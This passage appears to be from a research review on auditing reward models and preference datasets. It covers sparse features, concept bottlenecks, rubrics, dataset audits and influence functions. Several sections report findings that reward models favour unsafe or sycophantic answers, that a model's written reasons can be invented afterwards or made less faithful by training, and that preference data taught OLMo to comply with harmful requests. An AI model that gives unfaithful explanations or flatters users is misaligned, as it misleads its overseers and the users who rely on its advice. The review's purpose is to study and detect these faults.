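|---|---|---|---|
| Selected feature directions (SparseRM) | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Feature strengths | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Full hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

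Random directions did nearly as well as the selected ones, so SparseRM's accuracy is weak evidence that the selected directions capture distinct human preferences. The feature strengths, the most readable input, were less accurate than the selected directions on all three datasets. Policies trained on data filtered by SparseRM did better by 0.3 to 1.2 points than those trained on data filtered using the full hidden state, perhaps because the selected directions change less when the model moves from training examples to its own answers.

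### Concept bottlenecks and decision trees

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts, then computes its result from those predictions alone. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reward models, using ten concepts that include truthfulness, safety and readability. As in ArmoRM, the score is a weighted sum with weights that depend on the prompt, but the concept labels are comparisons, recording which of two answers is more truthful, for example, or more readable. The model also estimates its uncertainty about each concept, which the researchers use to choose the labels most worth collecting. Across five training runs, this method learned the concepts faster than collecting labels at random and predicted overall preferences about as accurately.

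We can learn little about human preferences from this experiment, though, because GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and Laguna and colleagues calculated the overall preference labels as a weighted sum of those same ten concepts. The concepts therefore explain every preference in this dataset by construction, but real annotators might care about something that isn't on the list. Laguna and colleagues also don't compare the design with an ordinary reward model, so we don't know how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy.

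Laguna and colleagues warn about leakage, which occurs when a concept score carries information other than the concept. Suppose annotators like long answers and "length" isn't one of the ten concepts. Training rewards the model for predicting their choices, so the model may learn to give long answers slightly higher readability scores. The readability score would still look accurate when tested alone, but an auditor reading the explanation would underestimate the effect of length.

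*Preference learning in shades of gray* (April 2026) takes a less strict approach, adding measured features such as length, toxicity and whether the answer is a refusal to a model's ordinary text representation. The best version had an AUC of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the opaque representation still affects the score, so the researchers had to use standard after-the-fact methods to estimate what each input contributed.

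Decision trees come closest to a full trace from a score to the comparisons behind it. A reward tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a situation and ends at a "leaf" with a fixed score. In *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), one tree for a flying task had 17 leaves and had correctly learned to give a low reward below an altitude of 50. The researchers could trace the score of one low-reward leaf to four recorded flights, and from there to the comparisons involving those flights. They also knew the true reward, which is rare, and the tree's predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with it. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same approach, and a person can read the decision path for every prediction as text.

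These trees work because a few numbers, such as altitude, describe a flight well, but nobody has a comparable list of measurements for advice on a headache. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) extends trees to images without hand-made features, and reports that they can often train a policy about as well as larger neural networks. The researchers could also see from a tree that it had learned the wrong objective before they trained any policy on it. But each question in such a tree is a learned pattern, and people have to infer its meaning from examples, as they do with sparse features.

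### Inferences that people can correct

All of these designs explain a preference to an auditor, but they give the person who holds it no chance to object. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people read and edit what a model infers from their choices. For many pairs of options, a language model first suggests reasons for choosing each option, then groups the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. A judging model compares options on each dimension, and the researchers use those judgements to find a matching direction in the model's representation of the options.

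After someone chooses between two films, the system displays its three strongest inferences in words, for example that the person loves emotionally rich stories. In one version the person confirms or deletes each inference. In the other they change its level on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The model then fits a weight θ for each dimension by minimising:

choice loss + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ_stated‖²

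The choice loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, the middle term penalizes large weights, and the last term pulls the weights towards the person's stated preferences. If μ is zero, those preferences have no effect.

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran two experiments. In one, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 people chose films. Each person made 20 choices. Limiting the model to the named dimensions, rather than to the same number of random directions, improved its predictions by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. The table shows the further change when people could also correct the inferences. Participants rated how much they preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, and a positive number favours the version with corrections.

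| Way of correcting | Dilemmas, accuracy | Dilemmas, preference | Films, accuracy | Films, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm or delete | +4.5 points | +0.47 | −0.7 points | +1.07 |
| Change the level | +2.3 points | +0.64 | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

Confirming or deleting inferences about films didn't improve the predictions (the small drop was not significant), but people clearly preferred the resulting summaries. A developer therefore can't establish that an explanation is accurate by asking people whether it describes them well.

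This kind of feedback could still add information that a preference comparison lacks. If an annotator chose the cautious mortgage answer and then deleted the inference "prefers a gentle tone", the deletion would rule out one possible reason for the choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues found dimensions for language-model answers, including conciseness, structure and clarity, but didn't test them with people. The 15 dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas, so they would leave many differences between two pieces of advice undescribed.

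### Rubrics and written reasons

A developer can also write the criteria first and have a language model grade answers against them. Suppose a doctor writes this rubric for a question about a bad headache.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the pain came on suddenly | 3 |
| Tells the user to get emergency care if it did | 5 |
| Explains the reason in plain language | 2 |

The reward is the number of points earned divided by 10. The advice to lie down in a dark room, from Bean and colleagues' study, would lose at least half the points. The developer can trace the lost points to a particular line and ask the doctor who wrote it why it is worth five points. The developer can't do this with a label on a preference comparison, or with criteria that researchers infer from old comparisons.

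Graders can apply the same rubric differently. Suppose an answer asks about sudden onset, explains itself clearly, and says to "get help quickly if the pain is severe". Under the doctor's rubric, a lenient grader would accept this as meeting the second criterion and give a reward of 1.0, while a strict one would give 0.5. Wang and colleagues' decision to keep two versions of "helpfulness" reflects this problem, since the name of a criterion doesn't determine how a judge will apply it. Even when we know who wrote a rubric, it may not have the effect they wanted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that rubrics that emphasised empathy made a model agree with users inappropriately more often.

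Some reward models write an explanation before or alongside their verdict, which seems to fill this gap. Their accuracy is broadly similar to that of ordinary reward models. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on data filtered by JudgeLM and GRAM, which both produce text, scored 78.8% and 79.3% on a safety test, compared with 78.7% for the policy that used a standard reward model. On RewardBench 2, general-purpose language models acting as judges scored from 64.9 (GPT-4o) to 72.3 (GPT-4.1), compared with 71.8 for Skywork.

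A reward model can write "the answer gives a clear emergency warning" even if it scored the answer for its length. If training checks only whether the verdict matches the annotator's label, a true reason and an invented one earn the same reward. Adding a second model to grade the reasons doesn't solve this. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, points out that a reward model receives only text, so it can't distinguish the reasoning that produced an answer from a justification added afterwards. Rewarding convincing explanations may make them more fluent rather than more honest.

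Researchers call a stated reason "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached its result. *RFEval* (2026) tests for this using only the model's text. The reasoning and the answer must support the same position, and inserting reasoning for a different position must change the model's later reasoning or its conclusion. For the headache grader, a tester could insert "the answer gives no emergency warning" and check whether the score falls. A fall would show that the written reason can affect the score, but not that it was the only or main influence.

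Language models often fall short of this standard. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which biased prompts changed models' answers but the models' explanations never mentioned the bias. It also reports *RFEval*'s finding that reinforcement-learning-style training can make reasoning less faithful without changing accuracy. A developer who monitors only how often a grader agrees with annotators could miss that change.

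Rewarding faithfulness directly doesn't necessarily help either. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested this on models that reason in writing before deciding whether to act. One version earned extra reward when its decisions depended on its written reasoning, which the researchers measured by altering the reasoning and checking whether the decision changed. On held-out tests, this version was no more faithful than the original model or one trained only for accuracy, and it didn't improve even on the measure the reward targeted.

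The researchers suggest that the measure was at fault because it mostly detected whether reasoning was present, not what it said. If deleting a headache grader's written reason changes its score by 1.0, and replacing the reason with irrelevant filler of the same length changes it by 0.9, only about 0.1 of the effect depends on the content. A tester who tried only the deletion would conclude that the reason mattered a great deal. *Why2Speak* also found that three training runs with the same accuracy reward differed more than the two kinds of reward did, so an apparent improvement in a single run could easily be due to chance.

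These experiments tested models that solve problems or choose actions, so the results may not carry over exactly to models that grade advice. The survey describes a reward model that receives both the text and estimates of which internal states caused an answer, which helps it detect explanations that don't match the computation. For a rubric, the developer can run a simpler check that doesn't rely on the grader's stated reasons: delete only the emergency warning from a good answer and see whether the score drops by exactly five points.

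## What preference datasets contain

A preference comparison doesn't state the criteria behind the choice. If annotators usually favour answers with an emergency warning, that criterion appears only as a pattern across many labels. Researchers can look for such patterns in the dataset itself, without needing a reward model. They have found that the preferred kinds of answer differ between popular datasets and are sometimes opposite.

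### Finding and naming differences between answers

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what annotators care about. It first converts both answers in a pair into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then subtracts one embedding from the other, which removes much of what the answers have in common. With the two mortgage answers, the subject of mortgages would largely cancel out, leaving differences such as caution and tone.

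A sparse autoencoder then re-expresses each difference as a few features:

e(A) − e(B) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Each d is a direction learned from the whole dataset, and each z is the strength of that feature in this pair. z is positive when answer A has more of the feature and negative when B does. The autoencoders described earlier had tens of thousands of features, but this one has only 32, of which about four are active in an average pair. Using more features produced more duplicates and didn't predict annotators' choices any better.

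GPT-5 names each feature by reading five pairs in which the feature is strong and describing what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better, if either does. The researchers define a feature's fidelity as the correlation between these marks and the feature's strength, and they keep only features whose fidelity is statistically significant.

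The last step relates each feature to the labels:

P(annotator prefers A) = sigmoid(α + β · z + γ · (words in A − words in B))

The last term controls for length. Without it, any feature common in long answers would seem preferred wherever annotators like long answers. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows this problem in a safety dataset, where some features that distinguished chosen from rejected answers closely tracked the difference in length.

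Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate. This is A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature, minus its chance when B has more. In data from LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), the change for refusing a request is −31 percentage points. Because the researchers shuffled the order of the answers, this corresponds to a refusing answer winning roughly 34.5% of comparisons with an equally long answer that refuses less, and losing 65.5%.

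### What a dataset can measure and what its annotators express

Labels can reveal a preference only about something that differs between the two answers in a pair. If both answers in every mortgage pair recommend keeping a cash reserve, the labels can't show whether annotators value that advice. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, the ways its paired answers differ, from its expressed preferences, the differences that predict the labels. Developers can find the measurable preferences without any labels, so they can check for gaps before paying annotators.

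Where a preference dataset's answers come from affects how they differ from one another. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with subjects such as abortion at all. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model, which was prompted to write four answers with diverse values. They differ more in content, such as whether they offer practical steps or suggest a change of mindset. A developer who wants to know when people will accept a refusal can probably learn more from PRISM.

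Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. Annotators generally favoured direct answers and structured formatting, but most other preferences were specific to one dataset. The table gives examples. The Reddit labels come from upvotes on comments, so nobody directly compared the two answers.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
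|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises practical steps over mindset | +17 |
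| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

These features come from separate autoencoders, so the researchers also had a language model look for the same 12 features in every dataset. Several preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured answers that stressed harms and negative consequences, while Community Alignment annotators disfavoured them.

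Movva and colleagues point out that a feature can predict choices without causing them. The sustainability result probably reflects annotators' objections to irrelevant advice rather than hostility to environmental concerns. In Community Alignment, 75% of annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In one of the examples, a person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer suggested renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the environment. A reward model could still learn from such choices to penalise sustainability in general. An adviser trained with it might then leave out energy efficiency when someone asks about replacing a boiler.

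Where the refusal feature was strongest, the refusing answer had usually declined a toxic request and the winning answer had complied. LMArena voters judge answers to their own requests. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats this as confounding, because such data can't show how people with other aims would have judged the same answers. Some votes may not reflect a real user's preference. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or as adversarial. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some of the comparisons for harmlessness. The two datasets may therefore differ on refusals partly because their annotators had different tasks, even if those people would have agreed when given the same task.

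### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues compared predictions from the sparse features with those of a reward model trained on the same data. The table gives the AUC for each (chance is 0.5). The last column gives the features' improvement over chance as a share of the reward model's.

| Dataset | Sparse features | Reward model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
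| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

No method could predict the labels perfectly, because people don't always repeat their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart. They favoured the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. This inconsistency also limits the reward model, so it doesn't explain why the features predict the labels less accurately than the reward model does.

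A more likely reason is that the features describe the answers but not the prompt. Refusing is right for some requests and wrong for others, so a single weight on refusal can't fit both cases. In HH-RLHF, letting the effect of an answer's embedding depend on the prompt raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. The reward model's AUC is still much higher, at 0.789, so an auditor with only the list of features would miss most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF.

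The names are also partial. On average, only 19.6 of the 32 features in a dataset received a name that passed the significance test, and the mean fidelity was 0.33. Fidelity is a correlation, so a name at that level accounts for about 11% of the variation in the feature's strength. Even a perfect name would fall short of 100%, because the checking model can give only three marks. Still, a name with this fidelity is best used as a guide to which pairs to read, as the researchers recommend.

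Community Alignment allows a more direct check because some annotators explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the features active in that pair, while 33.3% matched at least one of an equal number of randomly chosen inactive features. The judge ignored direction, so a feature for avoiding a subject would match an explanation that praised including it. The result shows that the features often concern what annotators noticed, but not that they correctly reflect what annotators liked.

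Community Alignment also records which annotator made each choice, so the researchers could look for disagreement between annotators. Annotators generally disliked paragraphs where a list would do, but an estimated 18% preferred the paragraphs. Averaging across all annotators would have hidden this group, just as pooling hid the clinicians in the rash example.

### Relabelling the unsafe comparisons

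A developer who finds an unwanted preference can try to remove it before training. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Its performance on the rest of the benchmark didn't change significantly.

Choosing at random would have scored 25%, so the reward model trained on the original labels tended to rate unsafe answers above safe ones. After the change, it was still wrong more than half the time. The researchers didn't train an adviser with it, so the effect on advice is unknown.

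Choosing which labels to reverse takes judgement. The 1,000 strongest examples mostly involve toxic requests, but reversing labels further down the list might reward refusals of reasonable questions, such as one about the maximum dose of a painkiller. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) instead finds suspect labels by checking whether an independent reward model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. This doesn't require naming a feature, but it uses one model's learned preferences to correct another's.

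Relabelling also complicates tracing, because a reversed label reflects the developer's judgement rather than the voter's. An auditor who saw only the edited data might conclude that LMArena users like refusals.

### Preferences as written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, a training method from Anthropic, a language model judges answers against a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the process by looking for a short list of principles that would reproduce existing labels. A language model reads each pair of answers and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the principles that agree most often with the labels form the final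 list.

The researchers tested the list by checking whether a language model that follows it can reproduce labels it hasn't seen. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, the model matched most of the human labels even without principles, so the list could improve agreement only a little. The researchers therefore reversed every label and generated new principles. The model then matched 61% of the reversed labels with the principles and 34% without them. The principles clearly contained information about the data but left a large share of the choices unexplained.

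Findeis and colleagues also found a conflict between datasets. A principle favouring neutrality over information agreed with 58.0% of the PRISM labels it applied to, but only 40.8% of those in Chatbot Arena. They warn that several lists of principles may fit the same labels equally well, as different reward functions can, and that annotators may not have used any of the principles.

Movva and colleagues compared their features with the principles by taking the top ten of each from five datasets. In a regression controlling for length, 43 of the 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles mentioned LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. The principles tended to be broader, such as answering directly with specifics, so they may be better for summarizing than for finding a particular fault.

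A fixed list of traits makes it easier to compare many datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) scores each trait from −1 to 1 by multiplying its agreement with the labels beyond chance by the share of pairs it applies to. In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, confident statements scored 0.10 and acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. If confidence had differed in every pair, 0.10 would mean that voters chose the more confident answer 55% of the time. This preference is small, but it conflicts with a person's need for an adviser to say when it isn't sure.

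The same tool shows that a preference can vary with the kind of annotator. In the MultiPref dataset, where experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo judged the same pairs, verbosity scored 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of expert labels, 0.37 for both sets of non-expert labels, and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. Replacing the experts with a language model would therefore make the data favour long answers somewhat more.

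An audit that uses a fixed list of values can also fail to show which values annotators preferred. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up a list of human values from the philosophical literature and used it to label 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF. Information seeking accounted for 37.0% and wisdom or knowledge for 30.8%, while justice and human or animal rights accounted for only 3.1%. Because they labelled chosen and rejected texts alike, these figures show which values came up in the conversations, and a value could come up often even if annotators rejected every answer that expressed it.

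### Whether the reward model learned the intended features

A description of the dataset shows what a reward model could learn, which may differ from what it does learn. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compare the two by applying a similar regression to the model's scores instead of the annotators' labels. GPT-4-Turbo marked every answer in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were targets that the developers wanted the model to learn, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoilers", such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which the model might pick up by accident. The researchers then fitted:

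r(prompt, answer) = α(prompt) + β₁ · feature₁ + … + β₁₉ · feature₁₉ + error

They dropped features that overlapped too much with others. The term α(prompt) absorbs differences between prompts. Each β is a "feature imprint", the number of points the score rises when that feature is present and the others stay the same.

Revel and colleagues measured an open reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness, an intended feature, rose from −0.85 to 2.09. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2.09 gives the harmless answer an 89% chance of being preferred if nothing else differs. The imprint of eloquence, an unintended feature, fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the trained model still rewarded it somewhat.

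After training, the reward model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance, but some of it may be reasonable disagreement with doubtful labels. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked against the label both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked in line with the label both times. Even trained annotators often disagree, as OpenAI's did for InstructGPT. However, GPT-4-Turbo and the reward model may share preferences that people don't have. The feature labels were sometimes unstable when the researchers switched to other language models.

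Revel and colleagues tested the spoilers more directly by having a language model change the style of a random 1% of the pairs while preserving their meaning. The reward model's accuracy in ranking these pairs fell from 74% to 71%. When rewriting made the chosen answer's tone less positive, the odds of a new error rose by 13%. An adviser trained with such a reward model would have a small incentive to sound more cheerful than the advice warrants.

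### Mixing datasets that disagree

Developers often combine several datasets, each reflecting different preferences. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of one open mixture of about 796,000 examples. The helpfulness part of HH-RLHF makes up 14% of the mixture, and Reddit data makes up 12%. GPT-4 labelled at least 45% of the examples, so an auditor cannot assume that the mixture records only human preferences.

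If two datasets disagree, their sizes can decide what the reward model learns. By the conversion used earlier, a refusing answer wins about 34.5% of comparisons in LMArena. In HH-RLHF, refusing a violent or illegal request wins about 57%. Suppose a mixture's comparisons about refusals come only from these two datasets, and x is LMArena's share:

pooled win rate for refusing = 0.345x + 0.57(1 − x)

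The rate falls below 50% once x passes about 31%. The two datasets contain different requests, so the exact threshold means little. But a developer who added LMArena data to make an adviser friendlier could also, without intending to, make it more willing to help with something dangerous.

The preferences may also fail to average out. A reward model's input includes the prompt, so the model could learn to score definitive answers higher when a question is worded casually, like those on Reddit, and hedged answers higher when the wording is more formal. Two people with the same headache might then get different advice because of how they write. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting mixtures can influence a model in unexpected ways, but they didn't test this by training a model on such a mixture.

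One alternative to simple pooling is to train several reward components and combine them according to the input, as *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does for simulated robots. Another is to choose a target, such as experts' questions, and give more weight to the training examples that help with it, as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* does. Choosing a target at least makes someone decide whose preferences should count, whereas with simple pooling that depends on which dataset is larger.

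A developer can't tell which comparisons produced a particular habit just from knowing what is in the mixture. If an adviser reassures people too readily about headaches, the habit could have come from the Reddit data, where users favoured unqualified answers. It could also have come from the base model, from imitation data, or from a few hundred medical comparisons too rare to form a feature of their own. To find out, the developer would have to retrain without the suspect comparisons or estimate how much each one affected the reward model.

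## Tracing behaviour to individual training examples

Measuring each comparison's effect by retraining without it would take far too much computation, because preference datasets often contain tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Influence functions instead use a model that has already been trained to estimate the effect of removing each comparison. In experiments so far, these estimates have been fairly good at finding doubtful labels. They have been much less reliable at predicting how a model's behaviour changes when a developer removes the data, and reinforcement learning makes that prediction even harder.

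### The influence formula worked by hand

Suppose that in each of ten comparisons, the two answers differ only in whether they agree with the user. Annotators preferred the agreeing answer in seven of them. The reward model has a single weight, w, which it adds to the score of any answer that agrees. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the agreeing answer is sigmoid(w). The loss is lowest when this chance is 7/10, which gives w = ln(7/3), or about 0.847.

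To measure how much comparison k matters, give it a little extra weight ε in the total loss:

total loss = ℓ₁(w) + … + ℓ₁₀(w) + ε · ℓ_k(w)

At the best value of w, the slope of the total loss is zero. As ε changes, w has to move just enough to keep the slope at zero:

H · (dw/dε) + g_k = 0, so dw/dε = −g_k / H

Here g_k is the slope of comparison k's own loss, and H is the curvature of the total loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as w changes. Removing the comparison corresponds to ε = −1, so:

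change in w after removal ≈ g_k / H

With p = 0.7, a comparison that favoured agreement has a slope of −(1 − p) = −0.3, and one that favoured dissent has a slope of p = 0.7. Each of the ten comparisons adds p(1 − p) = 0.21 to the curvature, so H = 2.1.

| Comparison removed | Predicted change in w | New best w | Actual change in w |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the seven favouring agreement | −0.3 / 2.1 = −0.143 | ln(6/3) = 0.693 | −0.154 |
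| One of the three favouring dissent | 0.7 / 2.1 = +0.333 | ln(7/2) = 1.253 | +0.405 |

The formula gets the direction right both times, but its estimate is 7% too small for the common label and 18% too small for the rare one. It assumes that the slopes and the curvature stay the same, which becomes less accurate the further w moves, so the estimate is worst for the most influential comparisons. Removing several comparisons at once can make the estimate useless. The predictions for all three dissenting labels add up to a change of +1.0, but without those labels every comparison favours agreement, and the best w is infinite.

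The seven labels that favoured agreement each have the same small influence. Removing any one lowers the predicted preference for agreement only from 70% to 67%, although together they produced the whole preference. A low influence score therefore doesn't show that a comparison is irrelevant, because many others may have the same effect.

A real reward model has millions of weights, and an auditor usually cares about its behaviour rather than any one weight. The general formula covers both:

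influence on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · g_k

Now g_k and ∇f are gradients, lists of slopes with one entry per weight, and H is a square table of curvatures. f can be anything the model computes, but is often its loss on a validation set.

Whether a label counts as harmful or helpful depends on the comparisons chosen for the validation set. Suppose the set is a single comparison in which the dissenting answer is better. Removing one of the seven agreeing labels would lower the validation loss by about 0.10 (0.7 × 0.143), so the label counts as harmful. If the agreeing answer were better, the same removal would raise the loss by about 0.04, so the label would count as helpful.

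### Finding doubtful labels

Min and colleagues applied the formula to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. They trained only a small set of added weights, but each gradient still had 42 million numbers, so H would have had 42 million rows and columns. They therefore used an approximation that replaces the inverse of H with dot products between gradients.

The next problem was storing the gradients, since each takes up 160 megabytes and 100,000 comparisons would need 16 terabytes. The researchers shuffled the numbers in each gradient, multiplied them by random factors and summed them into about 65,000 bins. This roughly preserves the dot products and reduces each gradient to 256 kilobytes, or about 26 gigabytes for the whole dataset. Compressing 100,000 gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. Without compression, the same job took 28.8 hours.

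The approximation sacrifices some accuracy, and its worst-case error grows with the square of the number of weights in a layer. Nobody can measure the loss directly because exact influence scores for a model this size would take too much computation. The researchers instead tested whether they could use the approximate scores to find errors they had planted.

They made two copies of 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data and reversed some labels in each. In the first copy, 6.56% of the comparisons then wrongly favoured the longer answer. In the second, 4.17% wrongly favoured the more sycophantic one. They scored each comparison by its influence on a validation set, in which the better answers were concise for the first copy and objective for the second.

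The scores had an AUC of 0.80 for length, so a planted label was scored as more harmful than an ordinary one 80% of the time. The AUC for sycophancy was 0.711, and other scoring methods reached about 0.6. Scores with an AUC of 0.711 are useful for deciding which comparisons to read first, but when only 4% of labels are bad, most of the comparisons they flag will probably be sound.

At the same rate of false alarms, the influence scores also detected more planted labels than GPT-4o did, 5.3% more for length and 14.8% more for sycophancy. However, the researchers asked GPT-4o which answer was more helpful, not whether the preferred answer flattered the user. A language model told what to look for might have done better.

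Reviewers found 47 mislabelled comparisons among the 100 flagged in the unaltered data, compared with 13 among 100 chosen at random. Of the other 53 flagged comparisons, they judged 38 to be correctly labelled and 15 to be ties.

A validation set of 50 comparisons was enough to detect the planted biases, but it had to resemble the training data. When the validation comparisons came from HelpSteer2 instead, the AUC fell to 0.620. This could be a problem for AI advisers, because the comparisons a clinic or debt charity could collect from its own experts may look quite different from a general-purpose training set.

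Min and colleagues also simulated using an expert's labels to correct a non-expert's criteria. The non-expert labelled 8,218 pairs by weighing correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and an expert with different weights labelled 432. They used influence scores to find which of the non-expert's labels hurt the model's predictions of the expert's choices, then adjusted the non-expert's weights. Agreement between the two rose by 15.8%. The two simulated people gave every answer the same scores on the four qualities and differed only in how they weighted them. A real lay annotator may fail to notice that a medical answer is wrong, and changing the weight on correctness wouldn't fix that.

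Deleting comparisons scored as harmful has helped little. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. They scored every comparison against 100 validation pairs, removed the worst 10% and retrained. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error on each accuracy figure is about ±3 points.

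They also tried gradient similarity, which omits H and needs less computation. It was better at finding helpful comparisons. Removing the 30% it ranked most helpful reduced the reward model to chance, while removing the 30% that influence functions ranked most helpful left it at about 56%. For harmful comparisons, gradient similarity did no better than random removal, which the researchers attribute to its ignoring curvature. But the two methods largely agreed on which comparisons were most harmful, so removing each method's picks would be unlikely to have very different effects. The small gain from influence functions may be noise.

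### Testing attributions by retraining

To test whether a mislabelled comparison causes a particular habit, a developer has to remove the suspected data, retrain the model and measure the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* with the actual preference data for OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on 378,341 pairs of answers using direct preference optimisation. GPT-4o had graded the answers against a rubric, so the data mostly reflect its judgement rather than that of human annotators.

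The researchers were investigating a change in behaviour after preference training. The model had begun to comply with some requests that it should have refused, under conditions that standard safety tests don't include. They described both the change and the data as directions in the model's internal state before preference training:

behaviour direction = average state over the new answer − average state over the old answer

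pair direction = average state over the chosen answer − average state over the rejected answer

The researchers averaged the behaviour direction over 150 prompts and ranked every training pair by the cosine similarity between its own direction and that average (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions). Removing 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and retraining the model reduced the unwanted behaviour by 63%. Reversing the labels of those pairs instead reduced it by 78%.

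Removing a pair is a better test of whether it caused a behaviour than reversing it, because a reversed pair teaches the opposite behaviour and could suppress a habit that the original pair never encouraged. The ranking cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language-model judge, and it worked better than either.

The researchers had found the problem without knowing what to look for. They compared a random sample of users' prompts with a random sample of training pairs and grouped those with similar directions. One group contained pairs in which the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. Other groups showed the model learning to use bold titles and to give longer replies to greetings. Each causal test requires retraining the model, so Xiao and Aranguri tested only one behaviour thoroughly.

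The same kind of method has much less effect on sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed up to 60,000 preference pairs from the data for OLMo 3, a later model in the family, and sycophancy barely changed. They argue that a model can pick up sycophancy from the model that wrote its training answers, even when the answers are neutral. If so, no small set of flattering comparisons is responsible, and an auditor could read every pair without finding one that looks like the cause.

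Rosser and Lee found the same difficulty with seven other behaviours in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 25,000 imitation examples, ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most behaviours, this reduced the behaviour no more than removing the same number of examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet the model told people that their feelings were valid just as often after the top 10% were removed. Refusal was the only behaviour that removal clearly reduced.

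The researchers suspect that the model already had most of these habits before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant style that almost any assistant-like training brings out. Training on coding problems alone produced all seven behaviours to some degree, though refusal didn't rise above its original level. Reward models similarly inherit some preferences from their base models. The experiment used about 1% of the original data and a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, so the full training run could give different results.

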